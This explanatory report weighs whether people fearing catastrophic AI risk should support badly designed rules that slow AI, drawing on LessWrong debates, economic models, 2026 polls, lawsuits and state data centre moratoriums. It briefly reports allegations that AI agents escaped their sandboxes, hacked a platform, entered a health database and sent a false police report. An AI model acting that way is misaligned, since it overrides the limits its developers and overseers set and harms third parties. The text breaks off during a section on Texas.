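# Should people worried about catastrophic AI risk support badly designed regulation because it slows AI down?

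## The question and the background it needs

Some people who study artificial intelligence believe that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower a very large number of people. This possibility is called catastrophic AI risk. The two main ways it could happen are that developers lose control of a system or that somebody deliberately uses one to do enormous harm. Many people who believe this want AI development to slow down. But most rules that legislators propose have other purposes, such as holding down electricity bills or protecting children, and would slow AI only as a side effect. People who fear catastrophe disagree about whether to support such rules, especially when they are badly designed.

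Suppose a state senator has written a bill that would place a two-year moratorium (a legal halt) on building data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems. Constituents have complained about electricity costs and noise, and the senator asks a small AI safety group to endorse the bill. The group's staff came to this work because of AI risk rather than electricity costs, and they can see that fewer data centres might slow AI slightly. But a developer could build in a neighbouring state instead, and the staff suspect that the officials who call them for technical advice think the bill is silly.

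The AI safety field is already divided over versions of this choice. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article published in the magazine Transformer in spring 2026, reports the doubts of AI policy commentator Anton Leicht. He thinks that causes with popular appeal, such as data centre moratoriums, do not necessarily make good policy. He considers the field's best assets to be its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and thinks a badly run popular movement could ruin both. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised constituencies that take part will shape the result. The article leans towards McCoy's view. It also cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, which is a reason for the movement to seek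 allies, but also a sign that those allies may have little interest in its main concern.

### Why some people expect catastrophe, and why they want time

Developers train a modern AI model instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They start with a mathematical function containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and a training process repeatedly changes those numbers until the outputs score well. Developers can then measure what the model does on tests, but it is much harder to find out why it does it or what it will do in situations the tests didn't cover.

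The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against five AI companies, summarizes the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. The plaintiffs write that developers do not fully understand their systems and have no reliable way to make them behave as intended, while the systems keep getting more capable. At some point the systems may begin to improve themselves without human help, and after that people might be unable to control them or even follow what they are doing. Deliberate misuse could lead to disaster more directly, because a capable enough model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks.

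The plaintiffs allege that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their supposedly protected environments, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. They also cite other agents that year that got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A model that breaks into a website is still far from one that could overpower a government, but the incidents do support the narrower premise that the best-funded developers cannot yet keep their models within the limits they set.

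Some people at the companies building AI also worry about catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper discusses harms that could permanently destroy humanity. These statements are weaker evidence than they look, because "really badly" includes outcomes well short of extinction and nobody has a method for calculating such odds.

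People who accept some of this usually want more time. Researchers could use it to learn what happens inside a model and how to test it properly, and governments could use it to hire inspectors or negotiate with each other. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counted three things as slowing down: reducing the overall speed of progress, moving effort from riskier work to safer work, and halting certain kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. The senator's bill could only reduce the overall speed of progress.

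Grace also collected objections then circulating among people worried about catastrophic AI risk. Slowing one country, or the more careful companies, may hand the lead to someone worse. Safety research may be most useful just before dangerous systems arrive, in which case an early delay would help little. Progress might also come faster after a halt, because the chips, money and know-how that piled up during it could allow a sudden jump, a problem called overhang. Grace doubted many of these objections, and complained that people habitually treat a rule as worthless if it fails to stop every dangerous project. Such a rule could still delay AI by a few months, which is more than nothing. How much those months would be worth depends on who gets them and what they do with them.

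### What AI progress is made of

This report focuses on frontier delay, which is how long a measure postpones more capable frontier models (the most capable models of their day). A ban on chatbots in schools would reduce the use of existing models but might not delay more capable ones. To guess a measure's frontier delay, we need to know which ingredient of progress it affects, and it helps to distinguish five.

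Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. Algorithms are the designs and training methods that determine how much a developer gets out of a given amount of compute. Data includes text, computer code and, increasingly, practice tasks whose answers a machine can check. Money pays for the other inputs. Talent means the few thousand people who know how to do the work. AI systems now do a growing share of that work, so a rule that limits hiring would slow AI development less each year.

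Most measures act on one or two of these. A data centre moratorium restricts future compute in one place, while export controls on chips restrict it in particular countries. Privacy and copyright law can limit data. Liability for harm reduces funding by making investors nervous. Algorithms are the hardest to restrict because they are ideas, which people carry with them. Grace suggested that laboratories publish less, or that a journal certify results and withhold the details, and compared this to how the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues kept nuclear research from helping Germany in the 1940s.

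The ingredients can also partly substitute for one another, so a developer short of chips has more reason to look for efficient algorithms. A restriction causes delay only if it affects whatever is currently in short supply. A company that is waiting for chips, for example, is not delayed when a county refuses to let it put up another building. Displacement occurs when a restricted activity moves to a place or a developer that the rule does not cover.

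Even committed supporters of a halt worry about restricting the wrong input to AI. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) calls for an indefinite international moratorium on AI development, but argues that stopping new data centres is not enough. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who also runs a campaigning nonprofit, wants to restrict chips. Under a plan written with 26 researchers, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Krueger says governments could locate more than 99.9% of existing chips. The plan depends heavily on that figure, because any chips that stay hidden could still be used to train new models.

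### Weak, strong and badly designed rules

Arguments about this subject often confuse two properties of a rule. The first is how much it requires. Weak regulation requires little of developers, such as publishing a safety plan, while strong regulation requires a lot. For example, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would ban superintelligent AI outright and halt advanced development until a new federal regulator had set rules.

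The other property is how well a regulation's means fit its purpose. In badly designed regulation, they fit poorly. A weak rule can be well designed, for example if its drafters wanted only a published plan and the law ensures they get one. A strong rule can be well or badly designed too. So complaining that a bill does very little is different from complaining that it is badly made, and someone who wants maximum delay might accept a badly made bill far more readily than a weak one.

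Five kinds of bad design come up repeatedly. The examples are invented.

- Wrong target: a law meant to prevent AI-built weapons restricts customer-service chatbots.
- Wrong scope: a licensing rule for "automated systems" catches hospital spreadsheets, or a size threshold misses a smaller model that is just as dangerous.
- Unenforceable: a state forbids large training runs and gives nobody the power to inspect a data centre.
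- Captured by those it regulates: the biggest developers sit on the licensing board and write requirements that only they can afford to meet.
- Hard to repeal: a ballot measure puts a technical limit into a state constitution, where it stays after the technology has changed.

Whether a rule has the wrong target depends on the purpose it is judged against. The senator's moratorium might be a sensible way to hold down power bills, but it is badly aimed as a measure against catastrophe. It would be odd to blame the senator, who never proposed it for that purpose. The problem arises when the safety group supports the moratorium to prevent catastrophe.

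### From campaigning to opposing

A group deciding whether to support a bill has several options. It can campaign for the bill, spending money and staff time and asking its followers to call their representatives. It can endorse the bill, which takes less money and effort because the group only lends its name. It can ask for amendments, and lobbyists in American legislatures often attach a condition to their position, such as "support if amended" or "oppose unless amended". It can also stay silent or openly oppose the bill.

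These acts are different from privately hoping a bill passes. A person may be glad to see a crude bill pass and still think a safety group should not endorse it. A small group's endorsement probably changes a bill's chances very little, so the effect on the group's own standing could easily matter more than the effect on AI. For a large, well-funded campaign, the effect on AI may matter more. Staying silent also hurts a group's standing, because legislators remember who was missing when they needed help. And anyone publicly associated with an unpopular rule shares in the backlash, the political opposition that makes later rules harder to pass or keep.

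### Where things stand in December 2026

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take over in January. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the party stresses the need to regulate AI, while President Donald Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves but shown some openness to more guardrails. According to Krueger, voters also sided against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres. Krueger reads the elections as a demand to pause AI, but votes about local building projects are weak evidence for that, and Krueger has long wanted a pause. Still, legislators who saw those results will be writing bills, and some will want endorsements.

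Polls show that Americans generally think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held this view in February, while 19% were content with the pace and 2% found it too slow. An Associated Press-NORC survey in October, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found much the same. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans called the pace too fast, and roughly 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Another poll, reported in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026), put the share lower, at half of voters.

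Support for regulation in general is just as broad. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 68% of Americans, including 58% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The overall figure was 65% a few months earlier, so the change could be sampling noise. In a Fox News poll, 77% of voters called federal action extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

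Poll results on slowing or stopping AI seem to depend more on the wording and the sponsor. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, asked about the tradeoff directly, and its *Ted Cruz and Big Tech Want to Move Fast and Break People* reports that 57% of voters wanted more oversight even if it slowed progress. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove safety. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of likely voters backed the Sanders-Casar proposal when the polling firm Data for Progress described it to them. But the headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, was that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it. These results may be less contradictory than they look, since a pause "until" something happens can sound like a way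 of slowing down. None of them shows that voters prefer one policy to another, or that they would accept a badly designed one.

Some campaigners have gone to court without waiting for Congress. On 12 November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court to stop them from developing or deploying new models. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the groups call unlawful include letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence at all. The groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to the health or comfort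 of a whole community. Private plaintiffs under the statute must have lost money or property, which is presumably why the groups say the companies' conduct forced them to divert resources from other work.

Other lawsuits also seek to limit AI development. As Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, and they too want limits on self-improving models. After Florida's September request, an OpenAI spokesman said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards, though the timing does not show that the lawsuit caused the pause. The spokesman also objected that policy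 should apply to the whole industry rather than to one company.

The same objection applies, though less strongly, to the San Francisco case. An order would bind the five companies but not their competitors, including those in China. A judge with no technical staff would also have to decide what counts as a new frontier model. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims and no defendant had filed a response, so the case had not delayed frontier development.

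## The 2022 proposal to overregulate AI on purpose

In 2022 an author using the name of the agronomist Norman Borlaug posted *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members have long argued about AI risk. (Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend.) Under the heading "Slow down AI with stupid regulations", the author proposed slowing AI down by getting governments to regulate it badly. This approach is less direct than that of the plaintiffs in San Francisco, who are asking a judge to deal with the danger that worries them.

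Campaigners would start by lobbying for a committee on "AI bias and public welfare", which would have to approve almost every leading model before release. Universities would make AI researchers satisfy an ethics board before publishing, and would add requirements after each embarrassing incident. For publicity, campaigners would find people who had lost work to AI or suffered from a biased system, and bring them before legislators. The author feared extinction, but the campaign would hardly mention it.

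The author pointed to other industries as evidence that this could work. In this account, a few thousand residents had made American housing scarce by turning up at council meetings, weapons makers had grown slow because their contracts guaranteed them a percentage on top of their costs, and Germany was closing nuclear power stations in the middle of an energy crisis. The author reasoned that if societies can slow down whole industries by accident, campaigners could do the same to AI on purpose.

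### The argument in steps

Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Advanced AI may cause a catastrophe if developers build it before anyone knows how to control it.
2. Researchers are more likely to learn how to control it if they have more time.
3. Burdensome regulation slows industries down, even where almost nobody wants that result.
4. A rule can do this whatever its stated purpose, so legislators need not believe in catastrophic AI risk.
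5. Other governments tend to copy the United States, so American rules would spread.
6. People who fear catastrophe should therefore push for burdensome AI rules, on whatever grounds legislators will accept.

The conclusion also depends on the rules doing no comparable damage of their own, a premise missing from the list. Most of the replies concern that premise.

The examples make the premise about burdensome regulation look stronger than it is, because the author picked industries that had slowed down and left out those that found a way round their rules. Housing is also a poor comparison, since somebody who works in San Francisco can use a computer in Nevada but can't live in a house there. A company could train its next model while a committee decides whether to approve the last one for release, so the delay at the frontier could be much shorter than the wait for approval. One commenter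 noticed that the German example could even count against the proposal. Germany gave up nuclear power and burned more coal, and a crude AI rule might likewise suppress one kind of AI and favour a more dangerous kind that regulators notice less.

Other commenters disliked the deception. A group that gives false reasons for backing rules will lose people's trust when they find out, and this author had published the plan on a public website. That objection doesn't apply to a safety group that supports a senator's data centre bill and says openly that it wants AI to slow down, but it would apply if the group pretended that its motive was electricity prices.

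About a year later the post's author largely gave up the plan, saying it came out of an emotional time. The author now thought it would be better to require new systems to pass safety tests and be reasonably interpretable, meaning that people can tell what is going on inside them. The author also favored an eventual hard cap on training compute, which would fall as algorithms improved. This would still be strong regulation, but designed to suit its purpose.

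### Grace's more careful version

Katja Grace's essay, published that December, defends part of the same position without the deception. Grace only tentatively favours trying to slow AI, and most of the essay is about why people dismiss the idea so quickly. But she also addresses the worry that ignorant regulators will write the wrong rules, which she doesn't think matters much if the goal is only to slow down a broad area of activity. She argues that breaking a car takes far less understanding than making it run well, and that rules written by ignorant regulators slow things down every day, usually by accident.

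Elsewhere in the essay, she answers a separate objection, that nobody can stop a technology with enough economic value. She lists valuable technologies that people held back for safety or ethical reasons. She writes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, and this didn't require a treaty. These cases support her answer to that objection. They are weaker evidence about careless rules, because the vaccine regulator directly controlled the activity it stopped, and cloning disgusts people almost everywhere.

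The car analogy has another problem. Grace is right that obstruction needs little understanding, but people who fear catastrophe want to obstruct the work that makes models more capable while sparing the work that makes them safe, and both often happen in the same company and on the same computers. Obstructing only the first does take understanding. Grace concludes that poorly aimed efforts would probably slow AI progress on net, but they could do so without reducing the risk.

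### Who loses the time, and when

Several people replied that burdens fall hardest on whoever takes them seriously. Strict rules are likeliest to pass in countries where people worried about safety have influence, and within those countries the conscientious companies will comply most fully. Careful developers then fall behind, and their safety staff lose what influence they had. (Whether foreign rivals catch up is a large subject, which the chip export controls raise most directly.)

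This objection is strong against vague duties, because a company can choose how hard to comply. A careless company might spend an afternoon on a duty to "assess risks thoroughly", while a careful one spends several months. The objection is rather weak against limits on physical inputs, such as a refusal to connect a data centre to the grid, which delays both companies equally, provided that the limits cover the places where careless companies build. A developer with a comfortable lead can also lose some of it and still be ahead.

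Grace questions whether being first matters as much as the objection assumes. In one of her games, two players start with ten units each and decide whether to build AI. Building uses up one unit. If either or both build, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything, and if the world survives, a lone builder takes the other's ten units. If the other player builds, you lose six units on average by building too and ten by holding off. If the other player holds off, you lose one on average by building and nothing by waiting. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, and mutual restraint is stable if each can see that the other is holding off.

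Grace also made a spreadsheet model in which developers divide their effort between safety and capability, and half of one side's safety work benefits the other. The settings seem to favour racing: unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and a player who puts everything into safety cannot finish first. The best move is still to put everything into safety, because that gets the rival halfway to a safe system. Grace calls these models flawed, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that half of each side's safety work benefits the other, since a rival that spends nothing on safety may not read anyone else's research.

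The objection about timing is that safety research may be most productive late, when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. If people can win only a limited amount of delay, they would do better to save it until then. Grace lists this among the reasons for going fast now and says it could go either way. But delay helps with more than research. She points out that public opinion can change quickly, as it did about Covid in February 2020, and that a year's delay gives governments another year in which relations between them may improve.

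The timing argument has also weakened since 2022. Alignment researchers then had little to study that resembled the systems they feared, but by 2026 the agents described in the San Francisco complaint were breaking out of their test environments. An extra month should be more useful now than in 2022, unless overhang cancels the gain, a problem the federal moratorium bill raises.

### What governments want

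In *AI regulation is unsafe* (2024), the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argues that people worried about AI are wrong to look to governments, which have little reason to prevent a catastrophe whose costs fall mostly outside their borders and after the next election. Governments have much stronger reasons to protect organised groups, such as copyright holders, and to build weapons. They restrained civilian nuclear power, for example, while racing each other to build nuclear bombs. Regulation might therefore slow AI overall while speeding up its most dangerous uses.

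Tabarrok's main example of good intentions going wrong is the National Environmental Policy Act, one of the great successes of the American environmental movement of the 1970s. Tabarrok says the act has exemptions for oil, gas and highways but none for solar farms, wind farms or high-speed rail, so it now hinders efforts to cut carbon emissions. Tabarrok later added that the environmentalists had won the specific powers they asked for, so making specific demands doesn't prevent bad results. Fear of catastrophe can also end up supporting other causes. When OpenAI's Sam Altman testified in Congress in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's line about superhuman intelligence threatening humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

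One reader answered that government involvement in AI isn't a single quantity, since a state can leave companies alone and still spend heavily on military AI. Because companies do much of the basic research, a rule that slows them probably slows military AI too, even if it was meant to protect voice actors. Another reader found it odd to distrust politicians for their short horizons and then rely on firms that focus on the next quarter. Tabarrok replied that markets do reward foresight, since a retiring farmer won't exhaust the soil if that would lower the price of the farm. This is true of farms, but an AI company that causes a catastrophe loses at most its own value, while everyone else bears the rest of the damage.

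The prediction about political will has held up poorly. Tabarrok wrote in 2024 that no government would consider rules against AI acting on its own, but by September 2026 Sanders and Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The environmental example has held up better, and it suggests asking who would end up with the power a bill creates and what they would want to do with it in ten years.

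### Rules that make things worse

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn makes the argument in four short stories, published as *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. In one, a company's safety researcher worries that nobody has fully explored what a new model can do. After she searches for two months without finding anything dangerous, her manager orders her to stop and satisfy an agency that objects that the model has become slightly worse at recognising faces with tattoos or heavy piercings. Everyone at the company knows that the agency's rules are out of date. In another, a small group can't get permission to use enough compute for a harmless interpretability experiment, while defence contractors get permission by filling in a web form designed for organisations like them.

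In the third story, the United States bans nearly all AI work in a panic. Researchers carry on in less cautious countries, and within four years the world is back where it started. In the last story, a licensing law forbids large models that anyone can download. Everyone must then buy from three giant companies, which soon make more than half of all American manufactured goods and more or less run the country.

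The stories aren't evidence, and 1a3orn calls them archetypes, not predictions. The real precedents offered are the same environmental law and the ethics boards that supervise research on human subjects. But the first two stories describe a possibility Grace's argument leaves out, a rule that slows the wrong people within the AI industry. A commenter on *We can prevent progress*, another LessWrong post, suspects that American red tape would slow safety work more than anything else. Nobody in these exchanges measured the effect. It seems most likely where a rule requires paperwork for every experiment, since a small research group has no compliance department, and much less likely where a rule only limits the largest training runs.

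One reader answered 1a3orn by pointing to aviation, where manufacturers also waste effort on misdirected rules and regulators favour large established firms, yet flying is probably much safer than it would be without regulation. 1a3orn replied that people broadly agree on what makes a flight safe but disagree wildly about AI, so a law passed now might lock in the opinions of whoever happened to win. Aviation regulators also learn from crashes, whereas nobody could learn from an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, though people could learn from smaller accidents. Despite these differences, the comparison shows that rules can be clumsy and captured by industry and still save many lives. But because aviation rules aim at safety, they are a good precedent for a flawed safety law and a poor one for the 2022 plan, whose rules were never meant to improve safety.

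### Who ends up in control

The story about the three giant companies is a version of a broader fear that limiting compute would concentrate power. If the limits are strict enough to stop dangerous projects, somebody has to decide who may use large computers, and whoever decides gains enormous power if AI becomes as important as its developers expect. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the machine-learning site fast.ai, raises this concern about schemes that set and enforce standards for building models.

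In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that the controls that would satisfy someone nearly certain of doom have a significant chance of causing a catastrophe themselves, either through totalitarian government or because governments would be worse than companies at aligning AI. For someone who puts the risk from AI at 10%, those controls could be a bad trade.

Another participant, Wei Dai, who has "arguably lived under totalitarianism", drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that AI itself makes totalitarian rule more likely and that a pause would give people time to work out how to avoid it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks some rules would reduce the danger directly. For example, he argues that nobody could run a secret project if companies had to tell the public what their internal systems can do.

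The objection therefore applies more strongly to licensing than to blunter measures. A county that refuses permission for a data centre, for example, gives nobody control over AI. Kokotajlo similarly likes the simplicity of a pause because companies can corrupt a complicated scheme more easily, although even a pause might exempt the largest laboratories. A reader of *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a post about an economist's case against AI rules, accepts much of that case but still favours an international pause because it requires less technical competence from governments. A blunt rule can therefore be well designed if it restricts the right thing.

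### Whether the alternative is no rules at all

One commenter on the 2022 post rejected its central assumption, arguing that rules were coming anyway, so "stupid regulations" were not "the best hope we have", and that locking them in could make matters worse. Nuclear power is the usual example of rules that only tighten. Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) develops the same argument. Barnett expects that as AI becomes visibly more powerful, people will demand rules and governments will supply them, so people worried about AI risk should work on making those rules good. Barnett gave a 60 to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for catching deceptive models.

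Barnett cites the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 as an example of legislators getting technology wrong. The act made it illegal to break digital locks even where the copying itself was lawful, and critics say it discouraged research on computer security. An AI law could easily discourage safety research in the same way, since safety researchers spend much of their time trying to make models misbehave.

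Polls in 2026 show the public demand for regulation that Barnett predicted. Whether the government will meet that demand is less certain while the president prefers companies to police themselves. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes the related argument that governments should avoid overregulating now and build up the ability to regulate competently later. This protects the chance of a better law, but it relies on the government recognising the right moment and being able to act on it.

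Kokotajlo's answer to Tabarrok is the best short defence of imperfect rules. He writes that people who want regulation know it often misfires, but "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) He compares regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. Abiri (2025) supports the premise in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that countries which dismantle safety rules to win an AI race share the danger instead of gaining security. Ngo distrusts reasoning that starts from doom. He argues that the best hope for people who think everything is doomed is that they are wrong, in which case they should avoid doing damage.

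The surgery comparison works when the choice is between one operation and none, but a legislature can usually pass this bill, a different bill, or nothing this year and something next year. Kokotajlo also says that if he had a megaphone, he wouldn't use it to call for more AI regulation in general, because he wants particular rules that he thinks would work. He left OpenAI partly because he feared that the rules then under discussion would spare the big companies that most needed to pause. His argument supports choosing a flawed safety law over no law, but it gives little support to a law that would help safety only by accident.

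### A way to add it up

These arguments are about different quantities, and it helps to put them in one sum:

**Net benefit = (months of frontier delay × fall in risk per month) − (risk the measure adds) − (loss in the chance of a better law × what that law would achieve) − (benefits of AI forgone)**

All the terms must be in the same unit, here percentage points of catastrophic AI risk. The replies about careful developers, captured agencies and concentrated power belong in the second term, and Barnett's argument that rules are coming anyway belongs in the third.

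Suppose, purely for illustration, that a badly designed law delays the frontier by 3 months and each month of delay lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, for a total reduction of 0.3 points. Suppose also that a better law would lower the risk by 2 points, and that passing the bad one makes the better one 10 percentage points less likely, because voters turn against AI rules (the backlash that followed Colorado's law is the case to study) or because legislators think they have dealt with the subject. The lower chance of a better law offsets 0.2 points of the reduction. If the added risk and the forgone benefits are set at zero, the bad law lowers the risk by 0.1 points overall. If it makes the better law 20 points less likely, it raises the risk by 0.1 points overall. The two effects cancel at 15 points, and nobody can forecast legislation accurately enough to tell which side of that figure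 a law will fall on.

Someone more frightened of AI should not necessarily be more willing to support the bad law. Suppose the better law also works by delaying AI, so that its 2 points represent 20 months at 0.1 points each. If each month is worth ten times as much, so is the better law. The comparison is still between gaining 3 months now and losing 10% or 20% of 20 months later, which is 2 or 4 months. Greater fear does make the benefits forgone relatively less important, but it doesn't change the political tradeoff. The exception is someone who thinks a better law would come too late or never.

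### What a month of delay is worth

Few people have tried to estimate how much each month of delay reduces the risk. Kokotajlo did so in the comments on Tabarrok's essay. He guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would improve the chances of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points and would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. That is more than 0.8 points a month, eight times the illustrative figure, but it applies only to months around the arrival of AGI. Barnett, who put the total risk at not much above 10%, doubted that any measure could reduce it by that much. Kokotajlo called his figure an initial guess, and it is weak evidence.

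Economists and philosophers have worked more on the last term, the forgone benefits of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and has a 1% chance of ending humanity each year it runs. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If the risk is 2% a year, the best choice is not to start. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

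In his second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth rises to 10%, and in one version the death rate falls by half. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting. Risk aversion here measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer.

| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the deaths |
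|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

For people who are at all cautious, then, wealth alone justifies very little risk. Even infinite consumption raises the cutoff only to 7.1% at a risk aversion of 2, because wellbeing has a ceiling in the model. Longer lives justify far more risk, because the deaths AI prevents are measured in the same unit as the deaths it causes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be worth taking for humanity as a whole, and warns that selfish decision-makers would accept more.

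Jones's model leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, which is the whole case for delay. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the original code had missed some of the best solutions, and that pausing was the better choice in some cases once the code was corrected.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to establish the study of AI risk, examines delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), counting only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy whenever the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of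 1,400 years is about 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be a third. These cutoffs are the points where average life expectancy breaks even, which doesn't settle what risk is acceptable.

Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances. Unless the starting risk is very high and research is slow, the best delay is usually a few years at most, and when the starting risk is low it is often best not to wait at all. The version most relevant to crude regulation splits the wait into the time before AGI exists and a deliberate pause afterwards. Bostrom assumes that safety improves very fast for the first weeks or months after researchers have the real system to work on, fairly fast for about another year, and then slowly. In many cases, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years. Sometimes it is even better to speed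 up the first stage. In another version, the length of the pause depends on the results of safety tests.

A data centre moratorium or a copyright rule does nearly the reverse, because it lengthens the first stage by an amount that doesn't depend on any test. Bostrom also warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good."

People who fear catastrophe have good reasons to resist Bostrom's conclusion. He assumes fast progress after AGI arrives, which requires companies racing each other to stop at that point. He also overstates how many people would die during a delay. His model uses a constant death rate that leaves people 40 years to live, which means that 2.5% of them die every year, but the 170,000 daily deaths he cites come to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. And he leaves out future generations, whose loss makes extinction uniquely bad in the view of many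 people who worry about it. In the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Delay could also harm future generations, because a safe superintelligence might protect them from other disasters, such as engineered pandemics. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks combined. A commenter on the 2022 post calculated that if waiting from 2030 to 2050 reduced AI risk from 60% to 50%, other disasters would need a 20% chance of destroying humanity in those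 two decades to cancel the gain. The commenter knew of no other danger nearly that large.

Barnett proposed a simple test of whether delay benefits people alive now. About 0.7% of people die each year, so if AI would end ordinary death, a year's delay has to lower the risk by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worth it. A three-month delay would have to lower it by about 0.18 points. Subtracting that from the bad law's advantage of 0.1 points in the illustrative calculation leaves a loss of about 0.08. But if AI would prevent only a third of those deaths, the amount to subtract falls to about 0.06, and the law is worth having again, by 0.04 points.

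## State and local bans on data centres

On 4 June 2026, New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would stop the state for one year from issuing permits to new data centres with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. Less than six weeks later, while the bill awaited her signature, Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower executive order. According to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), no other state had imposed such restrictions.

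Hochul's order pauses environmental permits for data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more until state officials finish studying how these sites affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul has spoken of about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the text sets no deadline. The order exempts some data centres, including those that mainly serve medical care, education or manufacturing. The stated reason for the pause was demand for electricity. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that projects needing nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting for a grid connection in May, and that more than 8 of those gigawatts were added to the queue in 2025. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

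New York's legislators want stricter limits than the state's moratorium imposes. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) describes a rally on 2 December at which supporters urged Hochul to sign the stricter bill, which was then on its way to her desk. The bill's lower threshold might matter a lot to people living near a mid-sized site, but it would add little delay to frontier AI, because the campuses where developers train frontier models are far above both thresholds.

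Maine nearly acted before New York. Its legislature approved a ban on data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it, according to a table of state bills in the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner complained that the ban would stop a data centre planned in the town of Jay, at a closed paper mill that once employed more than 1,000 people. Maine did repeal all its tax subsidies for data centres, and the think tank CBPP found that it was the only state to do so in 2026.

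### The pause in Texas

The pause in Texas, where developers have been building much faster, closely followed the election calendar. Governor Greg Abbott signed a 20-year tax break for large data centres in 2015. In August 2026, while he was running for re-election and rural voters were complaining about water and power, he ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection and paused approvals to power up large new ones. On 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centre projects. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause a scam and predicted he would lift it the day after the election.

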